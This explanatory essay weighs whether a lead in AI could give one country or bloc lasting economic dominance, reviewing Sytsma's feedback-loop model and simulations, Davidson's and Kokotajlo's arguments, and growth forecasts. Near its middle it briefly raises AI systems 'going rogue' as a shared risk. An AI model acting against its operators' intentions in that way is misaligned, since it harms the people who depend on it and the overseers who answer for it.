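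He is right that no country kept a permanent lead in any of these technologies, but he understates how much a long temporary lead can achieve. Developed countries all have electricity and cars, while the countries in Comin and Mestieri's data that used such technologies less intensively fell far behind in income. He also omits steam power, which gave Britain a decisive military advantage for a time. British steamships helped to defeat China in the First Opium War, after which Britain took Hong Kong in 1842 and kept it until 1997, almost a century after its industrial lead had ended.

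Even a technology that a country either has or lacks may not give it lasting dominance. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years but did not use its bombs to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

Alexander makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If an AI could improve its own intelligence, and each improvement made the next easier, thousands of years of technical progress might take place in a few years or less. A country six months behind might then have no time to copy anything. Alexander thinks controlling the AI would then be more urgent than beating China, because nobody could check one version before the next replaced it. When he wrote, he doubted that AI would improve itself so quickly, because progress often depended on computing power, which an AI cannot increase just by becoming more intelligent.

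## Three feedback loops that could widen an AI lead

Alexander treats self-improving AI as the one exception to the pattern of leads fading. Sytsma's model of two competing economies includes this feedback loop and two others. Widely used AI systems produce data and experience that can improve them, and a country that earns more from AI can buy more hardware to run it. In principle, these two loops could widen a lead even if AI never speeds up AI research.

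In the model, a leader has a decisive economic advantage when the loops widen the gap faster than copying and catch-up investment narrow it. This does not depend on the size of the lead, so a country 5 percent ahead may have a decisive advantage even if another that is 50 percent ahead does not. Sytsma does not consider the advantage necessarily permanent, since policy or a large shock can change how strong the loops are.

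### Four gaps between two economies

The model has a leader and a follower, each a country or a group of allies. Each gap, like G in the simplest model of a lead, is a difference between natural logarithms, so a gap of 0.2 means the leader is about 22 percent ahead.

- The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how much each unit of work produces, whether a person or an AI system does it.
- The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how far AI adds to each economy's workforce.
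- The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in the chips, data centres and electricity available to run AI.
- The income gap, Δy, is the difference in output per person.

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people at every task. A bloc's workforce is then its human workers plus its AI workers, each of whom counts as η people, where η is between 1 and 16. The upper figure allows for AI that works around the clock and is also four times as efficient as a person. Income depends on this workforce, on technology, and on ordinary capital such as buildings and machines:

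Δy = 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz)

Here Δκ is the gap in ordinary capital per person, and 0.3 is capital's usual share of income. If investors respond quickly, Δκ grows to match Δx + Δz, and so does Δy. If they respond slowly, only 70 percent of a new lead shows up in income at first. With Δx and Δz both at 0.2, the leader's income is 49 percent above the follower's in the fast case but initially only 32 percent in the slow one. Half of that shortfall disappears after 8 to 14 years.

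### How the gaps change

Three equations give the yearly change in the other gaps:

dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β · min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ · max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The technology gap changes by itself at the rate λx, and a deployment lead adds to it. Only deployment that the hardware can support has this effect, because people learn nothing from systems that are not running. Better technology widens the deployment gap, while the follower's own adoption narrows it. If the leader's deployment lead exceeds its hardware lead, the shortage of hardware also narrows the deployment gap. Higher income pays for more hardware, while the follower's construction narrows the hardware gap.

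| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 | Assumption |
| λx | Rate at which a technology gap grows or fades by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of research; estimates of self-improvement |
| λz | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | Smartphones |
| λh | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times |
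| β | Effect of deployment on technology | 0 to 1 | Assumption |
| ρ | Effect of technology on deployment | 0 to 1 | Assumption |
| τ | Strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 | Assumption |
| μ | Effect of income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP |

The low end of μ matches recent worldwide spending on cloud computing, and the high end is roughly comparable to a wartime mobilisation. The head start lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, φ, ξ and ψ are zero and the feedback loops determine the outcome.

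Suppose, for example, that λx = λz = λh = −0.15, β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4, τ = 0.4 and μ = 0.05, and that investors respond quickly. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 in technology and deployment but only by 0.1 in hardware, the technology gap changes by −0.15 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.01 a year, so it shrinks. If the hardware lead is 0.2 instead, the gap changes by −0.03 + 0.04 = +0.01 a year, so it grows. The extra hardware puts more AI to work, which adds enough experience to outweigh the follower's imitation.

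Export controls could therefore widen an American lead in two ways. They deny chips to Chinese companies, and the larger hardware gap allows an American lead in deployment to have its full effect on technology.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If the leader's models can write code, design experiments and check results for the people building its next models, the leader improves its technology faster, which gives it still better research tools. If this effect is stronger than imitation, λx is positive and a technology lead grows even without the other loops.

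Faster progress alone is not enough to widen a lead, because the follower may speed up too. If the pace of progress rises by 10 percent a year and the follower stays six months behind, λx is about 0.1. If imitation also shortens that delay by 10 percent a year, λx is about zero.

Progress could slow down even if AI did much of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. If AI becomes more efficient but cannot take on new tasks, the tasks left to people eventually limit the pace of research. If it takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips are spread across more work. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if both efficiency and the range of tasks AI can do improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding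 new ideas.

With a positive λx, the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's grows exponentially, so the ratio grows faster than exponentially, but it never becomes infinite in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that researchers have neglected this kind of growth. He shows that growth towards infinity at a fixed date would require the time each loop takes to fall rapidly towards zero, which means training runs and experiments would have to become almost instantaneous.

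### Deployment that improves the technology

A hospital that uses AI to read scans finds out where the AI makes mistakes. If the developer can learn from those mistakes, the next version is better and more hospitals adopt it. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. It can widen a lead even when λx and λz are both negative, meaning the follower would catch up in both technology and deployment if neither affected the other.

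Whether it does depends on how much of a lead survives one trip round the loop. A steady technology lead supports a deployment lead ρ/|λz| times as large, the size at which new adoption just balances the follower's catching up. That deployment lead in turn supports a technology lead β/|λx| times its own size. Multiplying the two gives the condition for divergence when hardware is plentiful:

βρ > λxλz

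With the example values, a technology lead supports a deployment lead 2.7 times as large, which in turn supports a technology lead 1.3 times as large as the deployment lead. Each pass through the loop therefore multiplies the technology lead by about 3.6.

Because the links are multiplied together, one weak link can also stop the whole loop. If privacy law or customers' secrecy keeps developers from learning anything from hospitals, β is close to zero for that use, and wide adoption there does not improve the technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also measures a loop's strength as the product of its links. It shows that loops add up, so several that are individually too weak to sustain acceleration may do so together.

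### Income that buys more hardware

When hardware limits deployment, the flywheel slows because the leader must spend its extra income on data centres before it can run more AI, learn more and earn more. But the shortage can also protect the leader's position if the follower is too poor to build at the same pace. Sytsma calls this kind of lead a hardware moat.

A technology lead now supports a hardware lead μ/(|λh| − μ) times as large, and the hardware lead supports a technology lead β/|λx| times its own size. With fast investment, the gap widens if

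βμ > λx(λh + μ)

For the example values, βμ is 0.01 and the right-hand side is 0.015. Each pass through the loop returns only two-thirds of the lead, so the lead fades. The other stability conditions in Sytsma's appendix hold whenever λx is negative and the other values are within his ranges. Slow investment delays the effect on income but doesn't change either threshold.

The equations probably make the hardware loop too fast. In them, higher income starts to add usable hardware immediately, but according to Sytsma's own sources, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre takes up to 5.5 years. The follower could improve its technology or find other suppliers in the meantime.

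### Four imagined futures

Sytsma illustrates the loops with four archetypes, or sets of values. In the scaling wall, AI no longer improves quickly and all leads fade. In the intelligence explosion, λx is 0.1. The development flywheel has strong learning from deployment but fast imitation. The stable gap uses the example values above. The table applies the stability conditions to each archetype and shows how fast the logarithm of the gap eventually grows or shrinks.

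| Archetype | Lead after one trip round the loop, with plentiful hardware | With scarce hardware | Eventual change in the log gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.08 times | 0.01 times | Halves every 3 years |
| Stable gap | 3.6 times | 0.67 times | Halves every 32 years |
| Development flywheel | 20 times | 4.5 times | Doubles every 4.5 years |
| Intelligence explosion | Grows by itself | Grows by itself | Doubles every 5 years |

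The gap closes slowly. A 20 percent lead would shrink to about 12 percent after 20 years, so the lead would last a long time but not be permanent. The gap closes only because hardware is scarce. If the leader had all the hardware it could use, the gap would double about every five years.

The development flywheel would double the leader's gap every year if hardware were plentiful. In practice, deployment grows faster than the hardware supply, so the leader has to wait for new data centres and the gap widens at the slower rate in the table. In Sytsma's simulations, too, leads that began with the flywheel usually came to depend on reinvestment in hardware.

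### What 4,000 simulations produced

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each to see how often each outcome occurs, drawing the uncertain values at random from their ranges. He counted a run as convergent if the equations would eventually bring the two blocs back to parity. Among divergent runs, he singled out those in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

A hundredfold gap in income is extreme. Two blocs that started with equal incomes would reach it in 20 years only if the leader grew about 26 percentage points a year faster. At that gap, if both invested a tenth of their income in hardware, the leader would spend as much on hardware in one year as the follower's entire output over ten years.

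| Length of head start | Converge | Diverge, but stay below 100 times | Reach 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |
| All runs | 21% | 28% | 51% |

The length of the head start affects how soon the gap becomes extreme but has little effect on whether it eventually closes, which depends on the loops. In this model, a one-off delay to the leader therefore slows divergence but does not prevent it, unless the delay lets the follower get ahead, in which case the loops would favor the new leader.

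The divergent runs that stayed below the threshold made up more than a quarter of all runs. In these, the leader had what Sytsma defines as a decisive economic advantage, but after two decades it was on average only about 30 percent richer (an income ratio of 1.3). Many countries have closed gaps of that size, so such a lead need not be locked in.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had self-improving AI. The hardware loop accounted for 80 of the others and the flywheel alone for 2. In Sytsma's companion essay, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-improvement took only three years.

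### What a follower could still do

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could escape after the leader's income had reached five times its own. He tried two policy packages, each at three strengths. Full-stack denial slows the leader's research and restricts its access to hardware and investment. Ecosystem containment uses technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's products out of other countries, so the leader earns and learns less abroad.

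| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gaps prevented, with self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial works much better without self-improving AI because it can weaken several links of the hardware loop at once. When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of seven years without self-improving AI, but by just over one year with it.

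Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its strength. This fits the runs with self-improving AI, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it began early, but far fewer once the gap had grown. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about equally well at a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it worked three times as often as weak denial. These figures also come from only about 80 runs.

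The tested policies did poorly against self-improving AI partly because they were mild. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while the simulations use values up to 0.50. A cut of that size would turn about one in eight of the positive values negative, which is close to the share of hundredfold gaps that strong denial prevented. A policy that stopped most of the self-improvement would do better, but a follower would need a great deal of power over the leader to impose it.

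### How much depends on the chosen ranges

Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Because 62.5 percent of that range is above zero, in most runs a technology lead reinforces itself by assumption. Those runs must diverge, whatever the other values are. The shares of runs therefore reflect the ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities of what will happen.

About 78 percent of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. If those two rates stayed the same, the overall share of runs reaching that gap would depend on the share with a positive λx as follows.

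| Share of runs with a positive λx | Share reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5%, as in the simulations | 51% |

Sytsma calculates the upper limit of 0.50 from the pace of AI software progress. Recent progress has been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, or about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. He supposes that automated research would quadruple this rate, adding 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after rivals imitate it. Multiplying 4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 gives about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.50.

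The assumption that a quarter of the extra speed survives imitation is a guess. If only a tenth survived, the limit would be 0.21 and about 41 percent of the draws would be positive. The calculation also covers only the case where the leader alone has automated its research. If a rival did the same a year later, it would gain a similar speed-up, and the leader's extra speed would disappear.

The model also uses the number differently from how it was calculated. The calculation treats λx as the amount the gap grows each year, but the equation multiplies λx by the gap. The two agree only when the gap, Δx, is 1, which means the leader's technology is 2.7 times as productive. With a 10 percent lead, the equation makes the gap grow about a tenth as fast as the calculation implies, and with a fifty-fold lead, almost four times as fast. The model may therefore understate how quickly small leads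 grow and overstate how quickly large ones do.

Other research does not settle the sign of λx. Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of simulations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the research loop is still too weak to produce such acceleration, but is getting stronger. Both results concern the pace of AI progress rather than how much of it a leader can keep from a rival, so neither measures λx directly.

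The underlying data are also poor. The estimates of returns to software research in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. They come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, so some of the gains counted as software progress may have needed more chips.

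In one version of the model in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but they hardly can in a second version that allows for the rising cost of experiments on the largest models. If the second version is right, AI would speed up AI research much less without more hardware, and a positive λx would be harder to sustain.

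The assumed ranges also favor the flywheel. Sytsma found no earlier evidence on β or ρ and let both vary from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25. That product must exceed λxλz, which is never above 0.11 when λx is negative. With plentiful hardware, about 86 percent of the draws with a negative λx would diverge, but only about 44 percent did in the simulations because hardware was usually scarce. Smaller values of β and ρ would make the flywheel even rarer.

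### What the model leaves out

The assumption that AI can replace people at every task removes an important obstacle to growth. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix, but only by making AI and people imperfect substitutes. Suppose AI already supplies 100 times as much labour as people do. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, meaning that AI can replace people fairly easily, 10 percent more AI labour raises the effective workforce by about 9 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, meaning that work needs both, it raises the effective workforce by only about 0.1 percent. In that case, the leader's extra AI would have little effect on its income, and the loops that depend on income would weaken.

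The model's hardware limit depends on how much hardware each bloc has relative to the other, not on how much each needs. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. That is a Δh of 2.2, probably much larger than the gap in deployment, so hardware would not limit the American lead in the model. But American companies could still be short of chips, which would slow their learning.

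Sytsma's model also leaves out any direct effect of more hardware on technology, because that effect is hard to distinguish from the effect of deployment. Parrack argues that the effect matters, since more computing power lets a country run more AI researchers and experiments at once. If Parrack is right, the hardware loop is stronger than Sytsma's results suggest.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that AI leads will instead narrow, with cheap models eventually performing almost as well as expensive ones, because each increase in computing power improves a model by less than the last. The intuition, explained in a follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), is that performance has a ceiling, which the expensive model approaches first and the cheap one later. A ceiling is plausible for a test with a maximum score, but less so for the value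 of research, where there may always be a harder problem that only the better model can solve.

The model also keeps its values constant for 20 years. Cunningham and colleagues expect self-improvement to come in spurts, because some parts of AI development will improve more easily than others. For instance, a program that already uses its chips at half their theoretical capacity can only double in efficiency. Suppose λx is 0.3 for three years and then falls to −0.15. Without the other loops, a 20 percent lead grows to 57 percent in the first three years and shrinks back to 20 percent over the next six.

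With only two blocs and no trade in AI services, the follower cannot buy AI from the leader or from a third country. Buying AI would raise the follower's income and let it use better systems than it could build, but it might also give the follower less reason to develop its own. Trade could therefore shrink the gap or prolong it.

A different model of the same two countries can favour the follower. In *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), the United States keeps its lead while AI mainly assists workers. Once AI works independently, the number and ability of AI agents matter more, and China may narrow the gap or even overtake the United States. The results differ partly because this model assumes that China's agents multiply and improve quickly. Sytsma's equations give the follower no such advantage, so they could not show it overtaking the leader after the head start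 ends.

Sytsma also assumes that AI does what its operators intend. In the model, faster deployment only helps, but a leader that deployed unreliable systems in banks or power stations might lose income and have to withdraw them. The harm might also spread to other countries. Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, reports the economist Jason Furman's view that being first will matter only in some areas, while the risk of AI going rogue will be a shared problem. Such a failure could make both blocs poorer, which the income gap would not show because it measures only the difference between them.

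## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country could in principle dominate the others without a war by growing until their economies were tiny next to its own. Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of advanced AI, examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. He does not consider whether other countries would use force to prevent it. Unlike Sytsma's model, which has two blocs that do not trade, the essay covers the whole world economy, where trade and copying are the main obstacles to one country outgrowing the rest.

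### How the larger economy pulls away

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays constant, as at λ = 0 in the gap equation. A country that starts with an output of 25 therefore stays 1.25 times as large as one that starts with 20.

Growth could speed up if AI and robots did all the work. A country cannot turn extra output into extra adults, but it could turn it into extra robots, which would produce more output and pay for still more robots. Robots alone might only make growth faster but steady. If the larger economy also improved its technology more quickly, growth could become superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate itself rises as the economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

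Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start and t is the number of years. The growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times current output. With k = 0.001, the larger country starts out growing by 2.5 percent a year and the smaller by 2 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Ratio if both grew exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
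| 20 | 50 | 33 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 30 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 36 | 250 | 71 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| 39 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 | 1.25 |

The smaller economy stays exactly ten years behind while the ratio of the larger economy to the smaller one rises. In the gap equation, λ is positive from the start and rises from about 0.02 to 0.14 by year 36. The equation makes the larger economy infinite in year 40, so it can only describe the period before some physical limit slows growth.

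In a footnote to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson estimates how fast growth would have to become for one country to outgrow the rest. At today's growth of about 3 percent, a country with 50 percent more output than another is 14 years ahead. If output doubled every two years, 14 years would be seven doublings, and the leader would be 128 times as large. This assumes that both countries have been growing that fast for 14 years. On the hyperbolic curve, the follower is still growing more slowly when the leader reaches two-year doublings, so the leader is only about six times as large. It would be 128 times as large only once its output was doubling every four weeks. The leader would therefore need much faster growth than the footnote suggests, though Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks may be possible at the limits of technology.

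### Trade, and the need for half the world's output

Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Suppose every country gets the new technology at the same time, but the others trade with each other and not with the United States. With starting outputs of 25 for the United States and 75 for the others, and the same k as before, the American share would fall to 10 percent in ten years.

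The United States could not easily negotiate a way out of this position, since its economy would be the one to shrink if talks failed. Davidson adds that trade has not given the country a majority of world output in the past hundred years.

He concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. He thinks a lead in AI could bring the United States to that point, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States nearly three-quarters of world output. The same increase would take China from about a fifth to two-thirds.

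The British comparison only weakly supports this. Britain started with a very small share of the world economy, whereas a country that starts with a quarter of it has to take most of its gains from large rivals, which can respond. Davidson's alternative doesn't require such a rise in share, because the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

### Could the leader manage without foreign suppliers?

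No country makes everything a growing economy needs. If the United States were cut off from ASML, it would have to work out for itself how to build lithography machines, and its output would be lower in the meantime.

Davidson replies that a temporary loss might be worth accepting. If the United States already produced more than half of world output, and a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the American share would be unchanged and the United States could outgrow the others from there. It might also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell, or threaten to leave to get a deal that kept it growing faster than its partners. If output doubled every year, a few months of lost growth would be minor compared with lasting dominance.

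The reply works only if the break hurts everyone about equally. A leader with 60 percent of world output would end up merely level with the rest of the world if its output fell to a third while theirs fell only to a half. The country with the best AI may well be the more dependent side, because other countries control bottlenecks in the supply of advanced chips. It would need to replace its critical suppliers before it could credibly threaten to leave.

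### Copying, and why the factories may be abroad

Davidson finds one objection to his argument fairly convincing. Followers can copy technologies that the leader has to discover, which is partly why China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for decades. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign companies can also train models on the answers of any AI they can pay to use, and take apart any robot they can buy.

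Copying can be added to his equation. If the gap is small, it changes by approximately

dG/dt = (g − c)G

where g is the rate at which the two economies are growing and c is the rate at which copying closes the gap. If copying alone would shrink the gap by 15 percent a year, the leader pulls away only once growth exceeds about 15 percent a year. At anything like today's growth rates, the follower catches up.

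To reduce c, the leading country's government would have to stop many profitable sales. An American company that sells advanced robots to a German one considers what both companies gain, but not what other German companies will learn from the robots. Davidson says the government would need to ban such deals or charge foreigners for what they learn, and either would take a lot of coordination. Restricting sales would also make Americans poorer in the short run and exclude friendly democracies. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies form a bloc and extend today's chip controls to keep advanced AI from authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI systems might also restrict sales.

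Copying would be even harder to prevent if most of the new production took place abroad, as Davidson expects. AI can supply abundant scientific and engineering work, but manufacturing also requires factories, raw materials and, at first, human labour, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies could therefore earn the most by selling their systems to manufacturers worldwide. For example, an AI in an American data centre might direct workers in an existing German factory as they build the first advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. Other factories might go to regulatory havens, which attract an activity by allowing what other jurisdictions restrict. If the US government banned these sales, Chinese AI companies might make them instead.

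Who profits depends on competition. A single American company with no serious rival could charge the German manufacturer almost everything the AI was worth to it. If several companies offered similar systems, their prices would fall and the manufacturer would keep most of the gain.

A country might own most of the world's productive capital while producing much less than half of its output. If American companies owned factories in Germany, for example, the output would count towards Germany's economy, but the profits would go to Americans, who could use them to buy more factories. The American owners could also instruct their AI systems not to help anyone copy the factories' products. But the German government could still tax and regulate the factories, so the United States would have less control over them than over factories at home.

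### Would copying speed up too?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) to argue that one project could gain a decisive advantage even without a sudden jump in AI. He thinks Davidson overestimates copying, because people leak, spy and copy at human speed. If AI let China make technical progress a hundred times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere who bought a new Chinese product would still need months or years to work out how to make it, and by then it would be long obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because AI systems in a data centre would hold the secrets that people hold now.

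In the equation, Kokotajlo expects g to rise enormously while c stays near its present value, so almost any lead would eventually widen. Davidson answers that c would rise too, because goods would cross borders faster, companies would adopt them faster, and AI would do the copying. He sees no reason why AI should speed up invention more than imitation, since an imitator can learn from the finished product.

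Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed largely because they made different assumptions about what AI the followers would have. Kokotajlo imagined one country with superhuman AI and others with none for months or years. Davidson imagined that European companies could use American AI, or Chinese AI about six months behind it. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if followers had equally good systems. Davidson accepted that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. A follower with the older AI might then be unable to keep up.

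Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagree about whether followers would have time to catch up. Davidson expects rapid software progress to run out at some point, after which followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. If building factories and robots still took many years, followers would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial expansions to overlap, so the leader would already have most of the world's useful machinery by the time the others had comparable AI.

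Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of the world's useful machinery and everyone else's stays constant. To have more than half, the leader must more than triple its own. Doing so within a six-month lead would require a doubling time of less than four months. In his essay, Davidson guesses that machinery would double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate, the leader would need about 19 months. He has since said that faster doubling is more plausible than he first thought, because the software explosion might already have produced much better AI by then.

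Davidson makes a similar calculation for a single company. If it began with $1 trillion of machinery and had a nine-month monopoly on the best AI, it would need to double its machinery every month to exceed the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. He thinks this unlikely but not absurd. A company would coordinate better than a country and would have less trouble refusing deals that helped rivals.

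Suppliers might also prevent a fast takeover. ASML could demand a large share of the profits before it cooperated, or wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thinks a sufficiently capable AI could get around such a company, for example by hiring its staff or buying from its suppliers. Davidson thinks that would take the leader many months. If he is right, a six-month lead would be too short, unless the leader could stop everyone else from developing comparable AI.

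### Whom the winners might exclude next

Davidson's last objection is that a bloc outgrowing the rest would set a dangerous precedent. If 100 people each controlled an equal share of the economy, 51 of them could trade only with one another and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group.

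He gives several reasons why they might join anyway. Some may take the risk, as people who stage coups do. AI might make a promise never to split enforceable. He finds two other reasons more persuasive. A bloc may share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group within it could use to justify excluding the rest. And if the winner is one country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

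Shared ideology seems a weaker safeguard for America's allies than Davidson suggests. The United States alone produces about a quarter of world output, close to half the output of a bloc just over the threshold. A modest further lead in AI would give it more than half of the bloc's output, and it could then outgrow its partners without recruiting anyone. Allies that anticipated this would have reason to ask for AI technology, or part ownership of it, before helping to exclude China.

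### Turning a temporary lead into a permanent one in space

Growth on Earth would eventually reach physical limits. The leader would then stop pulling away, and followers could catch up by copying its technology. Davidson argues that the leader could avoid this by claiming resources nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest could remain far richer even after every country had the same technology.

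A country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources, even if this did not increase the lead. If a country with 90 percent of world output took 90 percent of the solar system's energy, its share would not change, but others could no longer catch up by learning. The philosopher William MacAskill warns in *How to make the future better* that a temporary technological advantage could become "permanent material superiority" in this way. A country with 60 percent of world output would gain a larger share only if being first let it take more than 60 percent of the resources.

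*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that one country would outgrow the rest of the world. The essay describes a swarm of solar collectors that powers asteroid mining, which provides material for more collectors. It estimates that a swarm would grow to about 80 times its original size in four years, so a rival that started then would have to spend $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. Collectors close to the sun could also shade those farther out.

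These figures rest on unpublished modelling of machines that nobody has built, and they do not show that the first country would stay ahead. If both swarms grow in the same way, the second reaches any given size four years after the first, unless the first has already taken the best orbits and materials and can defend them. Davidson, commenting on the essay, suspected that growth on Earth might settle the matter before space became important.

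A leading country would also have difficulty stopping rivals from reaching space. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* concludes that destroying satellites to fill orbits with debris would probably make launches more expensive and harder to schedule without blocking them.

Space law gives less protection. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which the Stimson Center quotes, rules out national appropriation of space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Its 113 parties include the United States, Russia and China. But American law already allows companies to mine asteroids, and a company could use a great deal of sunlight without its government claiming to own any part of space. The treaty has no enforcement body, so enforcing it would depend on states that could still oppose the leader.

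### Would AI make growth explode?

All of this depends on very fast growth, which Davidson acknowledges most economists do not expect. His case for it goes back to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), which defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, enough to double output every 2.6 years. World growth sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years because more output supported more people, who produced more and had more ideas. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and income per person in the leading countries has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. AI could restore the loop because the number of AI workers would rise with output.

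The recent history of computing gives reason to doubt that AI would let one country outgrow the rest of the world. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who notes that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Over that period, the American economy kept growing by about 2 percent a year.

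Jones explains this by "weak links", tasks that hold back the whole process when they do not improve. A company that designs a drug in an afternoon must still wait years for the clinical trial. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

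where s is the share of the economy's spending that goes on those tasks, and σ measures how easily other tasks can be replaced by the automated ones. The formula holds for σ below 1, which means that every task remains essential.

| Ease of substitution (σ) | Gain from infinite software (s = 2%) | Gain from infinite output of all cognitive work (s = one-third) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
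| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, even if machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for 95 percent of spending, output would rise only about 3.6-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

The full model also lets automation speed up research, which speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

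A national lead matters much more in the fast case than in the slow one. Suppose one country is ten years ahead of another on the same path and neither copies the other. In the slow case, the leader is about 22 percent richer at first and 28 percent richer in 2075, a gap that a little copying would close. In the fast case, the leader is already about twice as rich by 2040.

The historical basis for these cases is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated each year. If the true number were half ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

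Forecasts for the next decade also vary widely. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53 percent because many tasks are hard for AI to learn. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got about 0.7 percentage points every year, roughly ten times as much. Acemoglu's 0.53 percent figure depends on hard-to-learn tasks remaining difficult to automate, which is the point in dispute.

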